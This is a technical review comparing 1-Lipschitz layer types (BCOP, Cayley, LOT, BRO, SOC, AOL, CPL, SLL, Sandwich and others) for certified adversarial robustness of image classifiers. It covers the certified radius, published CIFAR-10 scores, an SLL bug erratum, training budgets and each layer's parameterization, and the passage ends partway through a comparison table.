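# 1-Lipschitz layer types compared: speed, memory and certified accuracy

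## What a 1-Lipschitz network certifies and why published scores do not rank the layers

A neural network that classifies images can change its prediction after an alteration too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such images adversarial examples. Many defences only make these examples harder to find, and better attacks have since weakened many of those defences. A certified defence proves that no alteration below a stated size can change the prediction for a given image. 1-Lipschitz networks are one family of certified defence, in which no layer moves two inputs further apart. The proof follows from that property and requires running the network only once.

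Other ways to certify a prediction take more computation. A complete verifier either proves that the prediction is stable or finds a counterexample, and this problem is NP-complete for ordinary networks, according to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). Randomized smoothing takes a vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the image. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and a single image can require up to 100,000 runs of the network, according to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024).

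### From one layer to the whole network

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2 \le L\,\|x-y\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

Distance here is Euclidean (l2), with each image flattened into a list of numbers. A function is 1-Lipschitz when its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix $M$, is the spectral norm of $M$, the largest factor by which $M$ can stretch a vector. Convolutions are linear too, so each one corresponds to a matrix, usually far too large to write out. For a nonlinear layer, the constant is the largest spectral norm, over all inputs, of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs.

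A square matrix is orthogonal when $M^\top M = I$. It then preserves every length, because $\|Mx\|^2 = x^\top M^\top M x = \|x\|^2$. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that a rectangular matrix with orthonormal columns also preserves every length. A matrix with fewer outputs than inputs must send some directions to zero, so even with orthonormal rows it is 1-Lipschitz but does not preserve every distance.

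Stacking layers multiplies the bounds on their Lipschitz constants. If $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $L_g$ and $f$ by at most $L_f$, applying one after the other stretches them by at most $L_f L_g$. A stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is therefore 1-Lipschitz at any depth. The constant of a sum, however, can be as large as the sum of the constants, so a plain skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, can break the bound. Residual layers need a different construction to stay 1-Lipschitz.

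The same product works for any network, but for an ordinary trained one it is so large that the proof is useless. 1-Lipschitz layers remove that problem but introduce another, which Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) call gradient norm attenuation in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*. A layer with a bound of 1 can only keep or shrink the gradient that passes back through it in training. After many layers, the network may respond to its input far more weakly than the bound allows. Orthogonal layers avoid this shrinkage, which is why many constructions aim for orthogonality even though the proof only requires a spectral norm of at most 1.

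### The certificate

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

Take the correct class $t$, any rival $i$, and a perturbation $\delta$ of the image. The gap $f_t - f_i$ is the scalar product of the score vector with a vector that holds $+1$ in place $t$, $-1$ in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt{2}$. In a 1-Lipschitz network the score vector moves by at most $\|\delta\|_2$, so the gap moves by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|\delta\|_2$. The worst case is a perturbation that lowers the correct score and raises the rival's by the same amount. Since every gap starts at the margin or above, the prediction survives whenever

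$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Li and colleagues give the general version for a network with Lipschitz constant $l$, where the right-hand side is also divided by $l$.

Suppose the correct class scores 0.80 and the runner-up 0.45. The margin is 0.35, so the certified radius is 0.35/1.414 = 0.247. Papers commonly test at a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, and this image passes. It fails at 72/255, or 0.282, which requires a margin of about 0.40. Failing means only that the image is not certified at that radius, and there may still be no successful attack within it.

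A large margin does not certify robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is also known. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz classifier has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

### Certified accuracy and the usual tests

The certificate proves that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius above a stated size. At radius zero, this is ordinary accuracy, usually called clean accuracy.

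Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under an actual attack is an upper bound, since an attack may miss the worst perturbation (*LiST*, 2026). The gap between the two can be wide. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) introduced the SLL layer in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* and ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on their largest CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy under attack was 70.3% at a radius of 36/255 and 39.4% at a radius of 1. They reported certified accuracies of 65.8% and 27.3%, both of which later turned out to be too high.

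The usual radii are 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 1, for pixel values that run from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by about 0.65 steps each. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32×32 images in 10 and 100 classes. Tiny ImageNet contains images from 200 classes of the larger ImageNet collection, shrunk to 64×64. Imagenette has ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, and Prach and colleagues use it at 256×256. The same radius allows a smaller average change per pixel in a bigger image. On Imagenette, 36/255 amounts to changing about 1% of the pixels by a single step, as the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* points out, so Imagenette scores at that radius are weak evidence of robustness to visible perturbations.

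### Why MaxMin replaces ReLU

A network needs a nonlinear function, called an activation, between its linear layers. The most common is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, so the certificate still holds. But ReLU also causes attenuation, because the gradient through a unit vanishes wherever ReLU outputs zero.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) considers networks with a single output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and 1-Lipschitz activations that act on each number separately and never decrease. It proves that if the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function. Such a network therefore cannot represent even the absolute value $|x|$.

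Their replacement, MaxMin, takes the activations in pairs and outputs the larger and then the smaller of each pair. This only reorders the numbers, so the Jacobian is a permutation matrix and gradients keep their length. For example, a length-preserving first layer can map $x$ to the pair $(x/\sqrt{2}, -x/\sqrt{2})$. MaxMin turns this into $(|x|/\sqrt{2}, -|x|/\sqrt{2})$, and a final layer that subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by $\sqrt{2}$ gives exactly $|x|$. With ReLU instead, and a final layer that adds the two entries and divides by $\sqrt{2}$, the result is $|x|/2$, which has half the slope and therefore half the margin and half the certified radius.

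The case against ReLU is weaker for residual networks. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove in *Approximation Theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed region. Two of the layer types, CPL and SLL, have that residual form and contain a ReLU. Prach and colleagues still got better results in preliminary trials when they put MaxMin between these layers.

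### Published scores for CIFAR-10

The technical appendix lists the best CIFAR-10 results published up to that time. In the table, BCOP, Cayley, SOC and LOT are orthogonal layers. AOL rescales weight columns, CPL divides by an estimate of the spectral norm, and SLL is derived from a semidefinite-programming condition. LiResNet is a network design, not a layer type. CRC is an add-on to the SOC network, and DDPM and EDM are the diffusion models that supplied extra training images. Accuracies are in percent.

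| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP Large | 2M | 72.1 | 58.2 | – | – | – |
| Cayley KW-Large | 2M | 75.3 | 59.1 | – | – | – |
| SOC LipNet-25 | 24M | 76.4 | 61.9 | – | – | – |
| AOL Large | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 23.7 |
| LOT LipNet-25 | 27M | 76.8 | 64.4 | 49.8 | 37.3 | – |
| SOC LipNet-15 + CRC | 21M | 79.4 | 67.0 | 52.6 | 38.3 | – |
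| CPL XL | 236M | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | – |
| SLL X-Large | 236M | 73.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| LOT + DDPM | 5M | 81.4 | 69.1 | – | – | – |
| GloRo LiResNet + DDPM | 49M | 82.1 | 70.1 | – | – | – |
| Cholesky LiResNet + EDM | 49M | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 53.5 | – |

The scores in the 36/255 column do not rank the layers, because the networks differ in more than their layers. The largest networks have more than a hundred times the parameters of the smallest. LOT appears twice, and the version trained with generated images scores 4.7 points higher with less than a fifth of the parameters, so the layer does not explain the difference. The order also depends on the radius. CPL XL is slightly ahead of AOL Large at 36/255 but 16 points behind it at 108/255.

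Training recipes also differ. Araujo and colleagues trained SLL for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training images). Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced the orthogonal layer BRO in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* and trained their main CIFAR networks for 800 epochs. They trained LipConvNet, the design behind the "LipNet" rows, for 200 epochs, following an older recipe. They also certify their main networks with a bound specific to a normalized last layer instead of margin/√2. In their table of earlier results, they reran only LiResNet and copied the other baselines from the literature.

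Set side by side, the two collections disagree at 36/255 even where the names nearly match:

| Name | Technical appendix | Lai and colleagues | Visible difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 59.1 (2M) | 61.4 (21M) | network size |
| SOC | 61.9 (24M) | 62.6 (27M) | depth 25 against 20 |
| SOC + CRC | 67.0 (21M) | 66.5 (40M) | depth 15 against 20 |
| LOT | 64.4 (27M) | 64.3 (18M) | depth 25 against 20 |
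| LiResNet | 70.1 and 78.1 (49M) | 69.8 (83M) | generated images only in the appendix's rows |
| SLL X-Large | 65.8 (236M) | 64.8 (236M) | none |

A bug explains the SLL row. The layer rescales its weights using ratios $q_j/q_i$ of learned positive numbers, and the original code added $10^{-6}$ to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With that term the layer is no longer 1-Lipschitz, so the certificates were invalid. The term is small enough to matter only where training has driven some $q_i$ close to zero, but it changed the scores substantially. Kai Hu and colleagues, who work on LiResNet, found the problem, and Araujo and colleagues published an erratum in October 2023 with two repairs. Replacing each $q$ by its exponential gives SLL X-Large 64.8% certified accuracy at 36/255. Training with the old formula and certifying with the exact one gives 64.6%.

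Lai and colleagues report the corrected results from the exponential version, while the technical appendix still has the old ones. The gap between the two sets grows with the radius, from 1.0 point at 36/255 to 2.7 at 72/255, 4.2 at 108/255 and 6.7 at 1. In the appendix's table, SLL X-Large beats AOL Large at every radius, but with the corrected results it leads only at 36/255.

Brau and colleagues decline to rank the constructions because, they say, the best choice depends on memory, compute, architecture and target radius. That seems right for published scores. Controlled experiments can provide a better basis for ranking, but only once it is clear which factors they hold equal.

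### What an equal budget can mean

Training every layer for the same number of epochs is the easiest rule to state, but it favours slow layers because it ignores how long each epoch takes. The technical appendix lists how many epochs each layer completes in two hours on CIFAR, in a network of about 25 million parameters on one A100 GPU. CPL completes 522, AOL 367, SLL 353, SOC 201, BCOP 94, Cayley 70 and LOT 11. At those rates, 200 epochs would take about 46 minutes with CPL and 36 hours with LOT.

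Comparing networks with equal parameter counts would favour compact parameterizations such as BCOP and BRO, and it would hide the extra computation in CPL and SLL. BCOP needs only a third of the parameters of a plain 3×3 convolution, so a BCOP network has to be wider to reach the same count. In the BRO paper's main comparison, a network with twelve BRO layers has 68 million parameters, while one with twelve SOC or SLL layers has 83 million. Sandwich, a relative of SLL, has about twice as many parameters as the others at equal width. CPL and SLL apply each kernel twice, so they compute two convolutions with the parameters of one.

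Cayley and LOT use a lot of memory because both transform the convolution into the frequency domain, where the kernel grows to the size of the image. To fit their GPUs, Lai and colleagues cut the Cayley network to six backbone layers and the LOT network to two, while the BRO, SLL and SOC networks had twelve. The scores in that experiment therefore compare networks that fit in GPU memory, which is useful to a practitioner but doesn't separate the effect of the layer type from that of depth. SOC has a milder memory problem because it stores the results of about five successive convolutions for every input during training.

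Prach and colleagues trained every layer type for the same wall-clock time (2, 10 or 24 hours on one GPU), so faster layers completed more epochs. This favours fast layers such as AOL, CPL and SLL, especially when the training time is short. It also makes the results depend on one machine and one implementation. On Imagenette, loading the images takes up a large part of the training time, and AOL, CPL and SLL complete almost the same number of epochs in the smallest network (136, 136 and 134), though faster storage might widen the differences.

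Even training times measured on identical hardware can be hard to compare, because networks may need different numerical precision. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) timed their ImageNet runs on a single machine with eight H100 GPUs, but they had to train LiResNet in 32-bit precision because its values occasionally overflowed in the 16-bit format bfloat16. These training budgets also exclude the computation needed to run the trained network. SOC applies repeated convolutions to compute up to twelve terms of a series for every new image, so a limit on inference time would put it at a disadvantage even where its training time seems moderate.

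## How each layer type keeps its Lipschitz constant at or below one

A weight matrix with spectral norm 1 can exceed that limit after a single step of gradient descent. Most 1-Lipschitz layers avoid this by training free parameters, which can take any value, and using a formula to turn them into weights that always obey the limit. That computation is the parameter transformation. It has to run at every training step, because the parameters keep changing. After training, a program can usually run it once and cache the resulting weights. The input transformation is whatever the layer then does to each image, and its cost never goes away. (LipNeXt has no such formula, because its optimizer moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.)

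The formulas are easier to compare when they all start from the same small matrix:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of $P$ are 1.618 and 0.618, which are the largest and smallest factors by which it scales a vector's length. An orthogonal matrix has all singular values equal to 1, and a 1-Lipschitz matrix has none above 1. $P$ is therefore neither orthogonal nor 1-Lipschitz, and the layer types correct this in different ways.

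### BCOP and Cholesky: orthogonal weights in their ordinary form

BCOP (Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization), the layer of Li and colleagues, relies on an iteration that Björck and Bowie published in 1971:

$$A_{i+1}=A_i\left(I+\tfrac12\,(I-A_i^\top A_i)\right).$$

Each step replaces every singular value $s$ with $s(3-s^2)/2$ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Values between 0 and 1 converge to 1, and Brau and colleagues note that rescaling the matrix first brings its singular values into that range. Starting from $P$, the iteration converges to a clockwise rotation by 26.6 degrees, the orthogonal matrix closest to $P$.

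BCOP builds a convolution kernel from smaller convolutions that are each orthogonal. Orthogonalizing the matrices inside the kernel would not make the convolution orthogonal, because the image patches that the kernel covers overlap. For a $k\times k$ kernel, BCOP learns $2k-1$ matrices and runs the Björck-Bowie iteration on each. One matrix becomes a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at every pixel. The others become 1×2 or 2×1 kernels, each consisting of a projection $\Pi$ and its complement $I-\Pi$. Each of these kernels leaves one part of the signal in place and moves the perpendicular part by one pixel, which preserves the signal's norm.

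Combining the pieces gives one ordinary $k\times k$ kernel. A 3×3 kernel with $c$ channels is built from five matrices. If every projection keeps half the channels, four of the five need only $c\times c/2$ numbers each, and the total is $3c^2$ instead of the usual $9c^2$. Training BCOP takes a lot of computation because of the repeated iterations, but these don't depend on the image size, and the trained layer runs as a plain convolution.

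Cholesky is a formula for dense layers, in which every output depends on every input. Kai Hu and colleagues introduced it in their work on LiResNet. From a free matrix $V$ it computes the lower-triangular matrix $L$ with $V^\top V=LL^\top$, and then sets

$$W=V L^{-\top}.$$

Since $W^\top W=L^{-1}(V^\top V)L^{-\top}=I$, $W$ is orthogonal without iteration. For $V=P$, the factor $L^\top$ is $P$, so $W$ is the identity matrix. Brau and colleagues list Cholesky only for dense weights. Lai and colleagues also used it as a convolutional backbone, with the same six-layer limit as Cayley, so their Cholesky convolution presumably relies on a Fourier transform too.

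### Cayley, LOT and BRO: one matrix per frequency

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. In this form, a circular convolution multiplies the $c$ channel values at each frequency by a separate $c\times c$ complex matrix. (In a circular convolution, a kernel that runs over one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge.) The Fourier transform preserves length, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when each of these matrices is orthogonal in the complex sense, where the conjugate transpose replaces the transpose. Any formula that orthogonalizes a matrix can therefore orthogonalize the convolution, one frequency at a time.

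The number of matrices grows with the image. A 3×3 kernel contains nine $c\times c$ matrices, but a 32×32 image has 1,024 frequencies, each with its own matrix. Because pixel values are real, almost half of these are redundant, which leaves 544 matrices to process. A 64×64 image leaves 2,112. A program can cache the finished matrices after training, but converting them back to pixels would give a kernel as large as the image. Brau and colleagues explain that the layer therefore stays in the frequency domain and needs a Fourier transform and its inverse for every input, even after training.

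Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, were the first to build one of the layers compared here in this way. From a free matrix $B$ they form $A=B-B^\top$. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that $A^\top=-A$. The weights are

$$Q=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

The inverse always exists because a skew-symmetric matrix has only imaginary eigenvalues, so $I+A$ cannot have an eigenvalue of zero. $Q$ is orthogonal because the two middle factors in $Q^\top Q=(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ commute, so the product reduces to $I$. Most of the computation in training comes from inverting one $c\times c$ matrix for every frequency at every step.

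For $B=P$ the result is a quarter turn. Multiplying this $A$ by a number $a$ gives a rotation by $2\arctan a$, which approaches a half turn as $a$ grows but never reaches it. The Cayley transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of $-1$, such as a half turn. Trockman and Kolter tried multiplying $Q$ by fixed random signs, which can produce such matrices, but this did not improve their results. They point out that BCOP cannot express every orthogonal convolution either. A Cayley layer cannot shrink an image by skipping pixels, because that step has no inverse. Their networks instead move neighbouring pixels into extra channels, which loses no information.

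LOT (Layer-wise Orthogonal Training) uses

$$Q=V(V^\top V)^{-1/2}$$

at each frequency. This is again the orthogonal matrix closest to $V$, so from $P$ it produces the same 26.6-degree rotation as the Björck-Bowie iteration. LOT finds the inverse square root with Newton's method. Starting from $Y_0=V^\top V$ and $Z_0=I$, it repeats

$$Y_{i+1}=\tfrac12\,Y_i(3I-Z_iY_i),\qquad Z_{i+1}=\tfrac12\,(3I-Z_iY_i)Z_i.$$

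The matrix $Z$ converges to the inverse square root, although Prach et al. and Lai et al. both print $Y$. For example, if $Y_0$ is the single number 0.25, $Y$ tends to its square root, 0.5, and $Z$ tends to its inverse square root, 2.

LOT runs ten of these steps in both training and evaluation. It takes much more memory than Cayley because, during training, the intermediate matrices of every step at every frequency must stay in memory for backpropagation. Lai and colleagues found that LOT was no longer orthogonal when they started $V$ from a standard random initialization instead of the identity.

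BRO (Block Reflector Orthogonal) needs no iteration. Its free matrix $V$ has $m$ rows and only $n<m$ columns, and the weights are

$$W=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

$W$ is a reflection that reverses every vector in the span of $V$'s columns and leaves every perpendicular vector unchanged, so it has $n$ eigenvalues of $-1$ and $m-n$ eigenvalues of $1$. If $V$ is the second column of $P$, the vector $(1,1)^\top$, then $W$ swaps the two coordinates and changes both signs. If $V$ is all of $P$, its columns span the plane and $W=-I$ whatever the parameter values, which is why $V$ must have fewer columns than rows.

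The matrix to invert at each frequency is only $n\times n$. Lai and colleagues set $n$ to half the number of channels in the backbone of most of their BRONet models and to an eighth in LipConvNet. A single BRO layer always produces a symmetric matrix, so it cannot represent most rotations. But two different reflections in a row make a rotation, and in Lai and colleagues' experiments deep BRO networks performed about as well as LOT and SOC networks.

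Like LOT, BRO pads the image with zeros before the Fourier transform to reduce wrap-around at the edges. It usually crops the border afterwards, which slightly reduces the signal's norm, so the layer is then not exactly orthogonal. The certificate still holds because neither padding nor cropping can increase a distance.

### SOC: a series of convolutions

SOC (Skew Orthogonal Convolution) also starts from a skew-symmetric matrix $A$, but it uses the matrix exponential

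$$\exp(A)=I+A+\frac{A^2}{2!}+\frac{A^3}{3!}+\cdots$$

The transpose of $\exp(A)$ is $\exp(-A)$, which is also its inverse, so $\exp(A)$ is orthogonal. When $A=P-P^\top$, it rotates by one radian, or 57.3 degrees. Unlike the Cayley transform, the exponential can produce a half turn, when $A=\pi(P-P^\top)$.

A convolution $L$ can be skew-symmetric too, and SOC then applies the series directly to the input:

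$$x\;\mapsto\;x+L\star x+\frac{L\star L\star x}{2!}+\cdots$$

Here $\star$ stands for convolution, and each term convolves the previous one again. The network cuts the series off after a few terms, which leaves a small error. SOC first uses a quick bound called Fantastic Four to rescale $L$ to a spectral norm of 1, which keeps the later terms small. As a result, the exact series turns no vector by more than one radian.

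Processing SOC's parameters takes little computation, and the amount does not depend on image size. Most of the computation is in the repeated convolutions. SOC applies these directly to the input, so it has no final kernel to cache.

*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) relates Cayley and SOC through the differential equation $dx/dt=Ax$ with a skew-symmetric $A$, whose solutions keep their length over time. The exponential used in SOC gives the exact solution, and the midpoint method, a standard numerical approximation, gives the Cayley transform. The simplest numerical method, which adds $Ax$ to $x$, does not work here because it increases distances.

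### AOL: rescaled columns

AOL gives up exact orthogonality in exchange for a cheap formula. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, multiply each column of a free matrix $P$ by its own factor:

$$W=PD,\qquad D_{ii}=\Big(\sum_j |P^\top P|_{ij}\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

The entries of $P^\top P$ are the scalar products between the columns of $P$, so a column shrinks more when it is long or overlaps strongly with other columns.

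For the example matrix, the calculation fits on a few lines:

$$P^\top P=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{row sums } 2 \text{ and } 3,\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}1/\sqrt2&0\\0&1/\sqrt3\end{pmatrix},$$

$$W=PD=\begin{pmatrix}1/\sqrt2&1/\sqrt3\\0&1/\sqrt3\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/\sqrt6\\1/\sqrt6&2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are the squared singular values of $W$. Their sum is the trace, 7/6, and their product is the determinant, 1/6, so they are 1 and 1/6. The layer therefore preserves the length of some vectors and shrinks others, to as little as 0.408 of their length. Dividing $P$ by its spectral norm would also give a largest singular value of 1, but the smaller one would be 0.382. AOL produces a matrix slightly closer to orthogonal, without computing the spectral norm.

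The proof uses only the inequality $2ab\le a^2+b^2$. For any symmetric matrix $M$ and any vector $w$,

$$w^\top M w\;\le\;\sum_{i,j}|M_{ij}|\,|w_i|\,|w_j|\;\le\;\sum_i\Big(\sum_j|M_{ij}|\Big)w_i^2.$$

With $M=P^\top P$ and $w=Dv$, the left-hand side becomes $\|PDv\|^2$. On the right-hand side, the factors in $D$ cancel the row sums and leave $\|v\|^2$.

The example reaches the limit of 1 because $P^\top P$ has no negative entries. With mixed signs, the bound can be loose. For three columns of length 1 in the plane, pointing at 0, 60 and −60 degrees, the absolute values in each row of $P^\top P$ sum to 2, but the rescaled matrix multiplies no vector's length by more than 0.866. Ten such layers would shrink a signal to less than a quarter of its length.

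When the columns are perpendicular, the bound is exact and the rescaled matrix has orthonormal columns. Prach and Lampert argue that training favours such matrices because they allow larger differences between the class scores. In a 3×3 convolution from a trained network, with Jacobian $J$, they found that most diagonal entries of $J^\top J$ were close to 1 and most others close to 0. Araujo and colleagues add a mathematical reason, which is that among all the column scalings that pass the same kind of row-sum test, AOL's brings the matrix closest to orthogonality. They also note that the test is stricter than the 1-Lipschitz property requires, as the three-column example illustrates.

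For a convolution, AOL computes one factor per input channel by convolving the kernel with itself. The amount of computation depends on the kernel size and the number of channels, but not on the image size. After training, the factors merge into the kernel, so prediction takes as much computation as with a standard convolution. Prach and Lampert initialize layers of equal input and output size to the identity map, where the bound is exact.

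### CPL and Lip-reg: estimating the norm

The most direct way to make a linear layer 1-Lipschitz is to divide its weights by their spectral norm. Power iteration estimates this norm without computing all the singular values. It takes a unit vector $v$, applies $W$ and then $W^\top$, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, and $\|Wv\|$ approaches the spectral norm from below. For $P$ and a start at $(1,0)^\top$, the estimates are 1, 1.581 and 1.617, and the true value is 1.618. Stopping early gives an estimate that is slightly too small, so a layer that divides by it can slightly exceed the bound. For a convolution, $v$ has the shape of an image, so the computation grows with image size, but each layer needs only one vector for the whole batch.

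Dividing by the norm sets the largest singular value to 1 and can leave the others far below it, so gradients still shrink. CPL (Convex Potential Layer), which Meunier and colleagues introduced, uses the norm in a residual layer instead:

$$h(x)=x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W\,\sigma(W^\top x+b),$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU, and $W$ and the bias $b$ are the free parameters. The expression $W\sigma(W^\top x+b)$ is the gradient of a convex function of $x$, so the layer takes one step of gradient descent on that function. Two points that both move downhill on a convex function do not move apart, provided that the steps are short enough. The limit on the step size is 2 divided by the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. That constant is at most $\|W\|_2^2$, so CPL takes the longest step that this bound allows.

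Meunier and colleagues run one power iteration per training step and 100 for the finished network. One is usually enough in training if the program reuses the vector from the previous step, because the weights change only slightly between steps. The double convolution, first with $W^\top$ and then with $W$, takes more computation than the power iteration.

Lip-reg layers, which LiResNet uses, leave the weights unconstrained. Training estimates each layer's norm by power iteration and multiplies the estimates to get a bound $L$ for the whole network. This bound then enters the loss. In GloRo, an early method of this kind, the network has an extra class with the score

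$$F_\bot(x)=\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)+\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the class with the highest score and $\varepsilon$ is the radius to certify. The prediction is certified at that radius exactly when the extra class does not win. Training can prevent it from winning by raising the margin or by lowering $L$, so the loss penalizes large norms without imposing a fixed limit. The finished network is generally not 1-Lipschitz, so its certificate has to take $L$ into account. The layer itself is a standard convolution with a standard cost per image.

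### SLL and Sandwich: layers from a semidefinite condition

A semidefinite program is an optimization problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Such programs give the tightest bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant that can be computed in polynomial time, but solving them during training becomes a bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons. SLL and Sandwich don't need a solver because they use formulas that satisfy the eigenvalue condition for any parameters.

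Araujo and colleagues start from a weight matrix $W$ and look for a diagonal matrix $T$ such that $T-W^\top W$ has no negative eigenvalues. Any such $T$ provides two 1-Lipschitz layers, one linear and one residual:

$$g(x)=WT^{-1/2}x+b,\qquad h(x)=x-2WT^{-1}\sigma(W^\top x+b).$$

For the linear layer, the condition on $T$ means that $WT^{-1/2}$ has spectral norm at most 1. In the residual layer, ReLU acts at a given input like a diagonal matrix $S$ of zeros and ones, so the Jacobian is $I-2WT^{-1}SW^\top$. The symmetric matrix $WT^{-1}SW^\top$ has eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. The proof also covers tanh and sigmoid but not MaxMin, so MaxMin cannot replace the ReLU inside the layer.

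Several of the layers above differ only in their choice of $T$. If $T$ is $\|W\|_2^2$ times the identity, $g$ is division by the spectral norm and $h$ is CPL. If $T$ holds the row sums of $|W^\top W|$, $g$ is AOL. SLL (SDP-based Lipschitz Layer) is the residual layer $h$ with a more flexible version of AOL's row sums:

$$T_{ii}=\sum_j |W^\top W|_{ij}\,\frac{q_j}{q_i}.$$

The positive numbers $q_i$ are learned along with $W$. For $W=P$, with $r=q_2/q_1$, this gives $T_{11}=1+r$ and $T_{22}=2+1/r$. At $r=1$ these are AOL's values, 2 and 3. At $r=1.618$ both equal 2.618, the square of the spectral norm, which is the value CPL uses. Training can lead to either of these ratios or to another one. SLL doesn't need the power iteration that CPL uses. It convolves the kernel with itself, as AOL does, so the amount of computation on its parameters does not depend on image size.

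Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, derive Sandwich from a semidefinite condition on the whole network. Their layer places the activation between two matrices and has no skip connection:

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\sigma\!\left(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B\,h_{\text{in}}+b\right).$$

$\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of learned positive numbers. $A$ and $B$ come from free matrices $X$ and $Y$ through an extended Cayley transform. With $Z=X-X^\top+Y^\top Y$,

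$$A^\top=(I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z),\qquad B^\top=-2Y(I+Z)^{-1}.$$

This guarantees that $AA^\top+BB^\top=I$, so the rows of the combined matrix $[A\;B]$ are perpendicular and have length 1.

With ReLU, the layer's Jacobian is $2A^\top SB$, where $S$ again marks the active units, because $\Psi$ and $\Psi^{-1}$ cancel. Deleting the rows of inactive units from $[A\;B]$ gives a matrix $R$ whose rows are still perpendicular and of length 1, so $2R^\top R-I$ is a reflection and preserves length. The Jacobian is one block of that reflection, and a block of a matrix cannot stretch a vector more than the whole matrix can, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

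Sandwich allows more freedom than layers that bound each weight matrix separately. The $A$ of one layer and the $B$ of the next multiply into a single weight matrix between two activations. This matrix can have a spectral norm above 1 while the whole network stays 1-Lipschitz. Wang and Manchester prove that their formula can produce every feedforward network that satisfies the semidefinite condition. Without its activation, the layer can also represent every 1-Lipschitz linear map.

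The convolutional version takes a lot of computation. It needs a matrix inverse for each frequency, as Cayley does. The activation has to act on pixels, so each layer applies two Fourier transforms and two inverse transforms to every input.

### Three properties that separate the layers

The table below sorts the layers by three properties. A layer has an ordinary cached kernel if, once trained, it can run as one or two standard convolutions. The image-size column covers only the computation on the parameters, because applying any convolution takes more computation on a larger image.

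The last column gives the setting at which a layer returns its input unchanged. Cayley does so at zero weights, and so does Lip-reg in LiResNet, where each block adds the convolution's output to its input. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, therefore pulls these two layers towards the identity. CPL and SLL need a strongly negative bias that switches every ReLU off. When the bias is zero, shrinking $W$ alone does not move them towards the identity, because the division by $\|W\|_2^2$ or $T$ cancels the change. AOL, LOT and Cholesky return their input unchanged only if their free matrix takes a suitable form, such as the identity. BRO never does, because it always reverses $n$ directions. Sandwich at zero parameters has $A=I$ and $B=0$, so its output does not depend on its input.

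| Layer | Ordinary cached kernel | Work on parameters depends on image size | Acts as the identity map |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | Yes | No | Only if its pieces cancel out |
| Cholesky (dense) | Yes, as a plain matrix | No | If $V$ is the identity |
| Cayley | No, one matrix per frequency | Yes | Easily, at zero weights |
| LOT | No, one matrix per frequency | Yes | If $V$ is the identity |
| BRO | No, one matrix per frequency | Yes | Never |
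| SOC | No, repeats the series for each input | No | Nearly, turns vectors by at most one radian |
| AOL | Yes | No | If $P$ is the identity |
| CPL | Yes, applied twice | Yes, through power iteration | Easily, with a strongly negative bias |
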